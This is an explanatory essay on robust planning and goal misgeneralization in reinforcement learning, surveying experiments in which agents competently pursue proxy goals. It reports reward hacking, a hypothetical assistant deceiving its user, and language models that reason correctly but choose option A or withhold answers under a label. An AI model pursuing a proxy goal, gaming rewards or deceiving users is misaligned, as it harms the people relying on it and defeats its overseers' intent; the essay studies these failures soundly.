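# Pessimism about dynamics versus pessimism about rewards and goals in AI safety

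## What can a cautious agent be pessimistic about?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical score, the reward, for what it does. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Engineers use the method for robot controllers and game-playing programs, and developers of language models use a version of it to make chatbots more helpful. The people who build an agent may be unsure how the world will respond to its actions, or whether the reward captures what they want.

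Pessimism is a long-standing way to handle uncertainty. The agent considers the possibilities that the evidence leaves open and chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case outcome. It can be pessimistic about dynamics, meaning how the world changes in response to actions, or about rewards and goals, meaning what it ought to achieve. The difference matters in AI safety because the two kinds of pessimism guard against different accidents. A delivery robot that plans for wet floors will cross them without falling, but it may still carry the parcel to the wrong address.

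### The corridor and its mathematics

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A small invented corridor helps to explain MDPs and most of the later arguments. It simplifies a video game that *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used to test trained agents.

The corridor has nine cells, numbered 1 to 9 from left to right, with a wall at each end. A robot starts in cell 5, and one of the other cells holds a coin. At each step the robot can move left, move right or stay. A trial ends when the robot enters the coin's cell or reaches cell 9.

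A state $s$ records everything about the situation that affects what happens next, here the robot's cell and the coin's cell. The dynamics, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. If the wheels always grip, "right" takes the robot from cell 5 to cell 6 with probability 1. If they slip one time in ten, the robot reaches cell 6 with probability 0.9 and stays in cell 5 with probability 0.1. The reward function $R(s, a, s')$ scores each step. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delay of three steps reduces a reward of 1 to 0.729. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP as the dynamics, reward function and discount factor, together with the set of states, the set of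 actions and a probability distribution over starting states.

A policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In current systems it is usually a neural network. The return of a trial is its discounted sum of rewards, and the value of a state is the return that the policy earns from there on average:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots\right]$$

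Here $r_k$ is the reward for the $k$th step after the agent starts from $s$.

Value also satisfies a recursive equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The value of a state is the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s, a, s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

This formula uses both the dynamics and the reward to calculate the value. An error in either can make the value wrong, and the source of the error can't be identified from the value alone.

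Many training algorithms estimate value with a separate network, the critic, which learns alongside the policy. The survey *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes a loop in which the policy picks an action, the critic estimates how good it was, and the algorithm adjusts the policy using the gap between successive estimates, after counting the reward received. The critic therefore learns to predict future reward, and its predictions can be wrong even where the reward function is right.

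### From training to deployment

Engineers train the robot in corridors where the coin always lies in cell 9. Two reward functions fit everything that happens in training. $R_{\text{coin}}$, the one the engineers intend, gives a reward of 1 when the robot takes the coin. $R_{\text{wall}}$ gives a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the right-hand wall. In the training corridors, both give it on exactly the same steps. The engineers then deploy the robot in a building where the coin lies in cell 1, as far to the left of the start as the wall cell is to the right.

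The state includes the coin's position, so moving the coin changes where a trial begins but not the transition probabilities. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of change in general terms. It calls each possible layout a level and treats the step from training to deployment as a change in how often each level occurs. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal (here, the wall) scores below the best achievable on the intended goal by more than a chosen margin. A share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels are distinguishing. The worrying case has $\alpha$ near 0 and $\beta$ near 1, and the corridor is the extreme version, with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$.

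*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) makes the simplifying assumption that there is a clean break between training and deployment, in order to isolate how new situations affect a policy that has stopped learning.

### Maximin and minimax regret

A pessimistic agent needs a set of possibilities, called the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$. Each member $u$ is one complete guess about whatever the agent does not know.

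Researchers have put different things in the set. In the robust planning problems that Benyamine and colleagues discuss, it contains transition probabilities, and the agent knows the reward. In Regan and Boutilier's *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), it contains reward functions, and the agent knows the dynamics. They argue that dynamics are often fairly stable and that an agent can learn them by observation. Rewards, they argue, vary between users, can't be observed directly outside a few simple settings, and depend on preferences that people find extremely hard to quantify precisely. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) allows both to be uncertain. Each member of its set pairs a transition function with a cost function, where a cost is a reward with its sign reversed.

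Given a set, the agent still needs a rule for choosing. Write $V_u(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ if $u$ is the truth. Maximin selects the policy whose worst outcome is best:

$$\pi_{\text{maximin}} \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} V_u(\pi)$$

Rigter and colleagues motivate their work with medical planning, where a model of the average patient leaves out differences in how individuals respond. In an invented example, treatment A scores 4 for both of two patient types, while treatment B scores 3 for type 1 and 10 for type 2. The worst scores are 4 for A and 3 for B, so maximin selects A.

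Regret measures something else, namely how far a policy falls short of the best that any policy could have done in the same case. Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest:

$$\text{Reg}_u(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_u(\pi') - V_u(\pi), \qquad \pi_{\text{regret}} \in \arg\min_{\pi} \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \text{Reg}_u(\pi)$$

For a type 1 patient the best available score is 4, so A has regret 0 and B has regret 1. For type 2 the best is 10, so A has regret 6 and B has regret 0. The largest regret is 6 for A and 1 for B, so the rule selects B. If the doctor may randomise, giving B with probability 6/7 lowers the largest expected regret to 6/7, whereas under maximin the doctor would still give A every time.

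Maximin is usually criticized as too conservative. Rigter and colleagues point to policies that perform poorly in most scenarios because they prepare for a single bad one. Maximin can also fail to distinguish between policies when some case is hopeless. For example, if we add a third type of patient whom neither treatment helps, both treatments have a worst score of 0, so maximin ranks A and B equally. Minimax regret still selects B, because a case in which no policy can do better adds no regret. Regan and Boutilier explain that minimax regret also provides a guarantee. If the chosen policy's largest regret is $\delta$, no other policy would have beaten it by more than $\delta$ in expectation, whichever member of the set turns out to be true.

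Minimax regret has its own oddity, in that adding an option can change which of the existing ones is chosen. In the original example with two patient types and no randomising, adding a treatment C that scores 12 with type 1 and 0 with type 2 makes the largest regrets 8 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C. The choice moves from B to A, although C wins under neither rule. Regan and Boutilier also note that Leonard Savage, the statistician who first suggested the criterion, did not endorse it. Minimax regret is also often harder to compute than maximin. A planner can often work out a maximin policy one step at a time, but doing the same with regret over rewards would give the imagined adversary too much power by letting it pick a different reward at every step. Regan and Boutilier therefore solve a series of larger optimisation problems that hold the reward fixed throughout.

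A planner with a probability for each member of $\mathcal{U}$ doesn't have to use maximin or minimax regret. It can maximise the average, or guard against a bad percentile rather than the worst case. Maximin and minimax regret also cover only the possibilities that someone has put in $\mathcal{U}$, and this limit matters a good deal for goals.

### Where the error sits

Ngo and colleagues describe an agent with separate learned models of dynamics and reward. The transition model predicts the next state, and the reward model predicts the reward of a state. To choose an action, the agent generates many candidate sequences of actions, uses the transition model to predict the states each would lead to, and adds up the rewards the reward model predicts for those states. PlaNet, a planning agent from 2018, works this way.

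An error in the transition model makes the agent mispredict the consequences of its actions. For example, the corridor robot might plan on the assumption that its wheels always grip, and arrive late or not at all. An error in the reward model makes the agent misjudge which consequences are good, as when the engineers meant $R_{\text{coin}}$ but the stored reward is $R_{\text{wall}}$. The two errors need separate fixes. Ngo and colleagues observe that if the reward model is biased, a better transition model can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

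Many agents have no such parts. A policy trained without a model is a single network that turns observations into actions, and the reward is not written down anywhere in it. The network can still behave as if it pursued a goal, and that goal is its implicit objective. The corridor robot may have received a correctly computed $R_{\text{coin}}$ throughout training and still have learned to head for the wall. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy's goal by its behaviour alone, so a network can have a goal under this definition without containing any representation of it.

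*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) offers some evidence that "implicit objective" is more than a label for whatever a network happens to do. Brown and Young trained 108 agents in small mazes, each containing one rewarded object of a particular colour and shape. Some agents had a single stage of training, and others had a second stage with a new target. The researchers then placed every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairings and 100 episodes per pairing, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had not determined these choices, but they were largely consistent. For each agent, the researchers used three quarters of the pairings to give each object a single score, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairings. These are toy mazes, and consistent choices do not show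 how the network produces them, but the results suggest that it makes sense to ask what goal a trained policy pursues, even where the training reward leaves the answer open.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent can model the world correctly and still learn the wrong goal. Suppose two goals, such as taking the coin and reaching the wall, have exactly the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some other situation every policy that is optimal for the wall does very badly on the coin. Now consider an agent that is competent at reaching the wall everywhere and whose model of the world is correct except for the goal. In training, its behaviour is optimal for both goals, so selecting for success at taking coins would not rule it out. In the other situation, it does very badly on the coin. The proof assumes that training may return any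 capable agent that does well in the training situations, so it shows that this failure is possible, but experiments are needed to find out how often it happens.

Langosco and colleagues draw the same distinction in terms of capabilities and goals, which they write roughly correspond to understanding the dynamics and the reward function. Capability misgeneralization (incompetence in new situations) is then mostly a failure about dynamics, and goal misgeneralization (competent pursuit of the wrong goal) is a failure about reward. The correspondence is only rough, since an agent's capabilities can fail even when the dynamics stay the same. When Shah and colleagues flipped one agent's view of its surroundings upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, although the surroundings worked as before.

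### Wrong reward, wrong reward model, wrong goal

Errors about reward need a further division, because three different mistakes can leave the robot standing at the wall.

A reward is misspecified when it does not match what the designers want. For example, they might write $R_{\text{wall}}$ because it is easier to measure, and the robot then receives the maximum reward for doing the wrong thing.

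Designers can train a network to predict human judgements instead of writing a reward formula, but this learned reward model can be wrong. Suppose people watch recordings of the corridor and mark the successes. Every success they see ends at the wall, so the network may learn to give high scores for reaching the wall, even though every mark was right. Ngo and colleagues cite language models whose text gets very high scores from a learned reward model but low scores from human raters. Sometimes the human judgements are wrong too. In another example from Ngo and colleagues, a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, and the human supervisors mistook this for a grasp. A reward model is at least an explicit component, so an engineer can show it a picture of the robot at the wall with the coin at the far end and read the score.

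Goal misgeneralization can occur without either mistake. The reward is correct on everything the robot encountered in training, but the policy has still learned to pursue something else. Langosco and colleagues offer a useful test, which is to score the unwanted behaviour with the reward function used in training. A high score means the reward is at fault, while a low score for competent behaviour means the policy is pursuing a different goal.

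The terminology is less settled than the test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reserves "specification gaming" for flawed specifications and associates goal misgeneralization with underspecified ones, where several goals fit the training data but differ on new data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead describes under-specification as a frequent cause of misspecified goals. It also notes that both failures can occur in one system. Suppose the engineers reward the robot for any shiny disc, but the trained robot ignores discs and heads for the wall. The engineers notice the mistake in the reward and rewrite it to cover only coins. If the only disc in the training corridors was the coin in cell 9, the old and new rewards are identical there, so further training in those corridors gives the robot no reason to change its behavior.

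## What happens when an agent's skills carry over to new situations but its goal does not?

The corridor robot may have learned only to step right whatever it observes, which would not count as competent pursuit of a goal. To show that an agent can keep its skills and still pursue the wrong goal, researchers need an environment in which even reaching the wrong place takes some skill. The first demonstrations used video games.

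### The founding experiments

In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Taking the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still dealt with the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

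The researchers next trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. They counted how often an agent died or got stuck, which is a failure of capability, and how often it reached the end without getting the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents far less likely to run past it, and doing so in a larger share of levels reduced this behavior further.

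Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and got the same failure. When they made the coin invisible, the agent trained on fixed coins earned almost the same reward as before, so it had probably been bumping into coins on its way rather than looking for them. (Langosco and colleagues' agents, however, missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it entirely would have.) When training coins could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, the agent learned to fetch coins from anywhere in the level.

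Variety in training helped less in a maze game where a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training, and at test time the mouse went to that corner and ignored the cheese elsewhere. When they scattered the training cheese over a region around the corner, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large. The 2% from CoinRun therefore can't be assumed to work in other environments. A likely reason is that a random coin can be anywhere in the level, so even a few of them clearly conflict with "run to the end", while cheese a square or two from the corner hardly conflicts with "go to the corner".

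Another maze experiment tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape. In training, the agent received a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a random place. At test time the maze held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach it). If the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, it pursued the wrong goal, but the training reward was equally consistent with seeking yellow things and seeking lines.

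Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this result by training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. They noticed that the original game shrinks the picture before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. After fixing this, they trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and, in this experiment, its training levels. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

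They attribute this to how the agents receive colour. Each agent gets separate images for red, green and blue light, and yellow shows up in both the red and the green one. An agent that learned to find its target in the red image can't see a green line there, so it goes for the gem, while an agent that used the green image can see the line. The apparent preference for colour over shape came largely from an arbitrary choice of channel, which a new random seed could change. The channels don't explain how a few of the agents behaved.

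In the mazes with coins and cheese, the proxy goal and the intended goal agreed perfectly during training, but the last of Langosco and colleagues' games shows that an agent can learn a proxy without perfect agreement. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was useful. In test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the trial trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues later trained agents on a version of this game, they counted the keys the agents carried and concluded that agents with low rewards were still capable enough to pursue the proxy.

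The researchers had designed all of these games to produce the failure, but Shah and colleagues found another case in an agent that other researchers had built to learn by observation. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from trial to trial. It receives a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one, and it can observe both. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow the partner. Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully, collecting penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It had the information it needed to notice the mistake, but its partner had never been wrong in training.

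### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by asking which of two explanations fits an agent's behaviour better. One treats the system as an agent that pursues some reward function $R$. The other treats it as a "device", a fixed table of responses such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left". Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the record of what the system did in one trial. Each explanation averages over many candidates, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand:

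$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would produce the trajectory $\tau$, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)$ is the probability that the device $d$ would produce it, and the $\eta$ terms are the prior weights. A policy's goal misgeneralizes if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories there.

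They tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using their own scripted trajectories rather than trained agents. The candidate goals were the accessible squares, and the candidate devices reacted only to the kind of square directly ahead. In the table, a smaller negative logarithm means a better explanation.

| Scripted behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability that it is an agent |
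|---|---|---|---|
| Goal stays in its training position, path leads straight to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moves, path leads to its old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moves, path wanders at random unless it meets the memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moves, path leads to its new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The comparison distinguishes purposeful movement from wandering, but it treats the paths to the old and new goals the same. The definition needs both parts because only the low reward distinguishes those two paths. The corridor robot would be a doubtful case, because the device "always step right" explains its path about as well as the goal of reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is hard to use beyond small examples. Sensible prior weights over goals are difficult to choose, and the sums quickly become too large to compute.

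Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't need these sums and applies to any learning system. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if it performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. The system is capable of a task if it would perform the task well after a little tuning, such as a new prompt or some further training, compared with what learning the task from scratch would take. Goal misgeneralization requires that, in the new setting, the system is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

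Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal. Suppose the robot's camera doesn't show anything to its left, and the robot gets past obstacles to the right-hand wall while the coin lies behind it. Their definition counts this as goal misgeneralization, since the robot acts purposefully and gets no reward. Shah and colleagues, who do require the capability, would call it a capability failure, because a little tuning wouldn't let the robot find the coin. The shrunken pictures in the original gem experiment raise the same problem, since an agent can't choose a line it can't see. The extra requirement matters when choosing a remedy, although "a little tuning" is vague and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

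### When it happens

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions necessary for this failure. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills. Otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions that fail in a new environment, leaving it without the skills to pursue even the wrong goal competently. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. The agent did well in training, so whatever it pursues must have agreed with the reward there.

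Both conditions are easy to meet, because almost any realistic task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. Training that is varied enough to build skill can still leave the goal ambiguous. The 100,000 CoinRun levels varied in layout and obstacles, which taught the agent to run and jump, but the coin was always at the end of the level.

The conditions are not sufficient, because an agent that meets both could still learn the intended goal. When two goals earn the same training reward, something other than the reward has to decide between them. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simple mathematical model of how this can happen. A system mixes several fixed policies, and policy $i$ acts with probability $w_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Training adjusts the numbers $z_i$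 to raise the average reward. If $r_i$ is the average training reward of policy $i$ and $\bar r = \sum_i w_i r_i$ is that of the whole mixture, gradient ascent gives

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Only training rewards appear in this equation, so a policy's behaviour outside training does not affect how its weight changes. A corridor robot might start as a mixture of a coin-seeker with weight 0.2, a wall-seeker with weight 0.4 and an aimless wanderer with weight 0.4, whose training rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The mixture's average reward is 0.6. The coin-seeker's $z$ value then rises at a rate of 0.08 and the wall-seeker's at 0.16, while the wanderer's falls. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy with less than the best reward goes to zero, and that among policies tied for the best reward, one that starts ahead keeps increasing its lead. Real networks are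 not mixtures of fixed policies, but the model shows how a correct reward can strengthen a preference that it did not create.

Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the real goal when the proxy uses simpler features, or features that the network picks up more easily, and when it provides feedback more often than the real goal does. For instance, an agent finds keys before it opens chests. The researchers compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

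Brown and Young measured such tendencies in their maze agents. An object's shape generally mattered more than its colour, the reverse of the original gem result. Agents trained to seek one object and then another kept valuing features of the first, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent put extra value on that feature and learned to value the new feature much less.

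Brown and Young fitted a model in which each feature has a learned weight and the value of an object depends on the weights of its features. Starting from zero weights, training on a goal object $g$ gives another object $o$ the value

$$v(o) = v(g)\,\frac{\phi_o^{\top} S S^{\top} \phi_g}{\phi_g^{\top} S S^{\top} \phi_g}$$

where $\phi$ lists an object's features as zeros and ones, and the matrix $S$ describes how readily the network learns each feature and confuses it with others. To take invented numbers, suppose that $SS^{\top}$ gives every shape a weight of 4 and every colour a weight of 1, with no confusion between features. After training on a red cross, a blue cross then has four fifths of the red cross's value, and a red ring has one fifth. Fitted only to agents with a single stage of training, the model also predicted the choices of agents with two stages. This is some progress towards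 predicting which proxy an agent will learn, although all the agents used one type of network and one learning algorithm, in one kind of maze.

### Why competent failure can be worse

An agent whose skills fail in a new situation tends to get stuck or move about aimlessly. Langosco and colleagues argue that the only danger from such an agent is that it causes an accident through incompetence, whereas an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. In the anti-expert case, according to Shah and colleagues, doing nothing or acting at random would usually earn a reward of 0 or 1, while skilfully following the wrong partner earned a heavily negative total.

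Whether an incompetent agent is safer than a competent one with the wrong goal depends on the environment. An agent that stands still among coloured spheres does no harm, but a self-driving lorry that freezes on a motorway could kill people. The case for incompetence being safer is stronger when the harm takes many correct steps to bring about, because an incompetent system is unlikely to complete them.

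An agent's competence can also create the new situation in which its goal fails. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent gathers apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy the monsters. Agents trained in trials of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around them. In trials of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in trials of 100 steps had experienced the time after the monsters were gone, and they behaved as intended. In another experiment, an agent that learned without restarting its environment became good at felling trees before it learned to leave enough standing for the forest to regrow. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent felled every tree and the forest never recovered.

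Shah and colleagues extend the argument with hypothetical cases. In one, an assistant has learned to handle a user's social plans by booking restaurants. When a pandemic starts and the user asks for a video call instead, the assistant falsely tells her that vaccination makes infection impossible. The case shows how knowledge of people could make a wrong goal more harmful, because an assistant that was bad at persuasion would have failed to change her mind.

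### Evidence from language models

Most of the early evidence comes from games, but Shah and colleagues also included a language model. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as $x + y - 3$, first asking for the value of each unknown. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher also performed well with one or three. With none, as in 6 + 2, it produced the question "What's 6?" before giving the answer, although its instructions were to give the value once all variables were known. Shah and colleagues describe its learned goal as asking at least one question before answering. This is a mild case, and the examples in the prompt took the place of training; there was no reinforcement learning on the task.

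Their other candidate was InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from mostly innocent questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the problem was the feedback. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is correct.

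Similar doubts apply to other bad behaviour in language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that models playing text versions of classic safety tests earned high visible rewards while doing poorly on a hidden safety objective, and that reinforcement learning widened the gap. In these tests, the visible reward itself was wrong. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralization alongside emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow subject makes a model misbehave broadly. But the fine-tuning data in studies of emergent misalignment often contains bad behaviour, such as harmful advice, so the feedback is not correct there either.

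A closer counterpart to CoinRun appeared in August 2026. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained small open language models on them by reinforcement learning. Every reward was accurate, but the correct answer was always option A, so a model earned the same reward by always choosing A as by solving the problems. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

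Like the smallest models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters failed. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%. The larger Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mostly kept solving the problems. Some of the models that failed could still do the mathematics. In one example, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters correctly worked out that the answer was 2, which was option D, and then chose A. Another language model, used to grade the answers, identified sound reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of this 3-billion-parameter model's answers, compared with 6% after training with shuffled options. A stricter check, which looked only for the correct final number in the reasoning, gave 19% and 0%.

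The habit sometimes spread to other subjects. Mishra and colleagues asked models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when killing was option A, and in none when it was option B. So the model picked A almost regardless of what A was, and had no preference for killing.

Whether this counts as goal misgeneralization depends on the definition. Shah and colleagues require that a model still be capable of the intended task, and the mismatches suggest that some models were. But "always choose A" takes no skill to follow, so it is close to a pure device in Langosco and colleagues' sense. A CoinRun agent has to jump over obstacles to reach the wrong place, whereas these models used their skill on the mathematics and then disregarded the result.

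Barzdukas and colleagues produced a failure that involves more competence by building it into a model before applying reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, a small Google model, to answer questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly when a question carries the label A and refuses when it carries the label B, while "Bob" does the opposite. The fine-tuned model took on each character about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40% to zero. Training had selected Alice, as their mathematical model predicts. The same pattern appeared in a variant where the unhelpful character, instead of refusing, gives the letter after the correct one, which it can do reliably only if it knows the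 right answer.

This shows that reinforcement learning with an accurate reward can produce a language model that is able to do a task but systematically does not do it under another label. Barzdukas and colleagues introduced the unwanted policy themselves, just as Mishra and colleagues put every correct answer at A, so neither experiment can show how often ordinary training produces such policies by itself. Shah and colleagues said much the same about many of their own examples in 2022.

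## Why does robustness to uncertain dynamics leave a wrong goal in place?

The CoinRun agents handled obstacles well but still ran past the coin. Operations researchers developed robust planning for a different failure, in which a planner has the right objective but misjudges how the world will respond. Robust planning is good at preventing that failure, but its mathematics shows why it can't be expected to correct a wrong goal.

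### Planning against a set of dynamics

A planner rarely knows the true transition probabilities, so it estimates them from records of what followed each action, and the estimates contain errors. Nilim and El Ghaoui point out in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the best policy is often very sensitive to these errors. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, independently proposed much the same remedy as they did, which researchers now call the robust MDP.

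For each state $s$ and action $a$, the planner has a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible distributions over next states. Following the maximin rule, it evaluates each policy by its expected return under the worst dynamics these sets allow, then chooses the policy for which that return is highest.

Without further restrictions, the problem is very hard. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, cite proofs that even checking whether one fixed policy's worst-case return stays above a threshold is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case in a reasonable time. Iyengar avoids this difficulty by assuming rectangularity. Under this assumption, what the adversary chooses for one state and action does not limit what it can choose elsewhere or later, so the whole uncertainty set is a product of separate sets:

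$$\mathcal{U} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}(s,a)$$

The worst case for the rest of a trial then splits into the worst next step and the worst continuation from wherever that step leads. The planner can therefore work one step at a time, using the robust Bellman equation:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a} \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{*}(s')\right]$$

This equation differs from the one for the best policy in an ordinary MDP only in the minimum over $p$. To solve it, the planner starts with any guess at the values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge.

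For well-chosen uncertainty sets, robustness adds little computation. Nilim and El Ghaoui also describe a path-planning example in their later journal article, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). The robust strategy had a much better worst-case expected travel time than the standard one, even when they only roughly guessed the level of uncertainty.

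A common choice is to include every distribution within some distance $\rho$ of the estimate. In *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025) use total variation distance, the amount of probability that the adversary would have to move from some outcomes to others. On two benchmark problems where the model of the dynamics was wrong, their robust planner had far fewer catastrophic failures and earned higher returns than the non-robust planner it was based on.

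Rectangularity can make the adversary more powerful than any real environment. Suppose a path has two exposed stretches and the wind keeps the same direction throughout a trial. A north wind gives the robot a 30% chance of falling on the first stretch and no chance on the second, while a south wind does the reverse. The robot has a 70% chance of getting across in either wind. A rectangular adversary can choose a north wind for the first stretch and a south wind for the second, which lowers that chance to 49% (0.7 × 0.7).

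Goyal and Grand-Clement reduce this excess caution by letting transition probabilities in different states depend on shared factors. They can still compute the best policy efficiently if the adversary chooses each factor independently of the others. An older alternative, s-rectangularity, requires the adversary's choices to be independent only between states. Its choices for different actions in the same state can depend on one another, and the best policy may then have to choose actions at random.

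A rectangular adversary can also change the dynamics each time the robot returns to the same state, although real transition probabilities are often fixed. Iyengar proves that this extra freedom does not lower the worst-case return of a policy that follows the same rule at every step.

### The guarantee and the reward it uses

The attraction of robust planning is its guarantee. If the true dynamics $P$ lie in the uncertainty set, a policy's actual expected return is at least as high as its robust value:

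$$V^{\pi}_{P}(s) \;\geq\; \min_{P' \in \mathcal{U}} V^{\pi}_{P'}(s)$$

Both sides of this inequality use the reward function that the engineers gave the planner, so if that function is a proxy for what they want, the guarantee applies only to the proxy.

Iyengar assumes the reward is certain and says this loses no generality. That is fair for random variation in a payoff, because a modeller can include the random part in the next state. It doesn't help when the reward formula scores the wrong thing. Doubt about the formula calls for a set of reward functions, and Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), treat uncertain rewards as a separate model.

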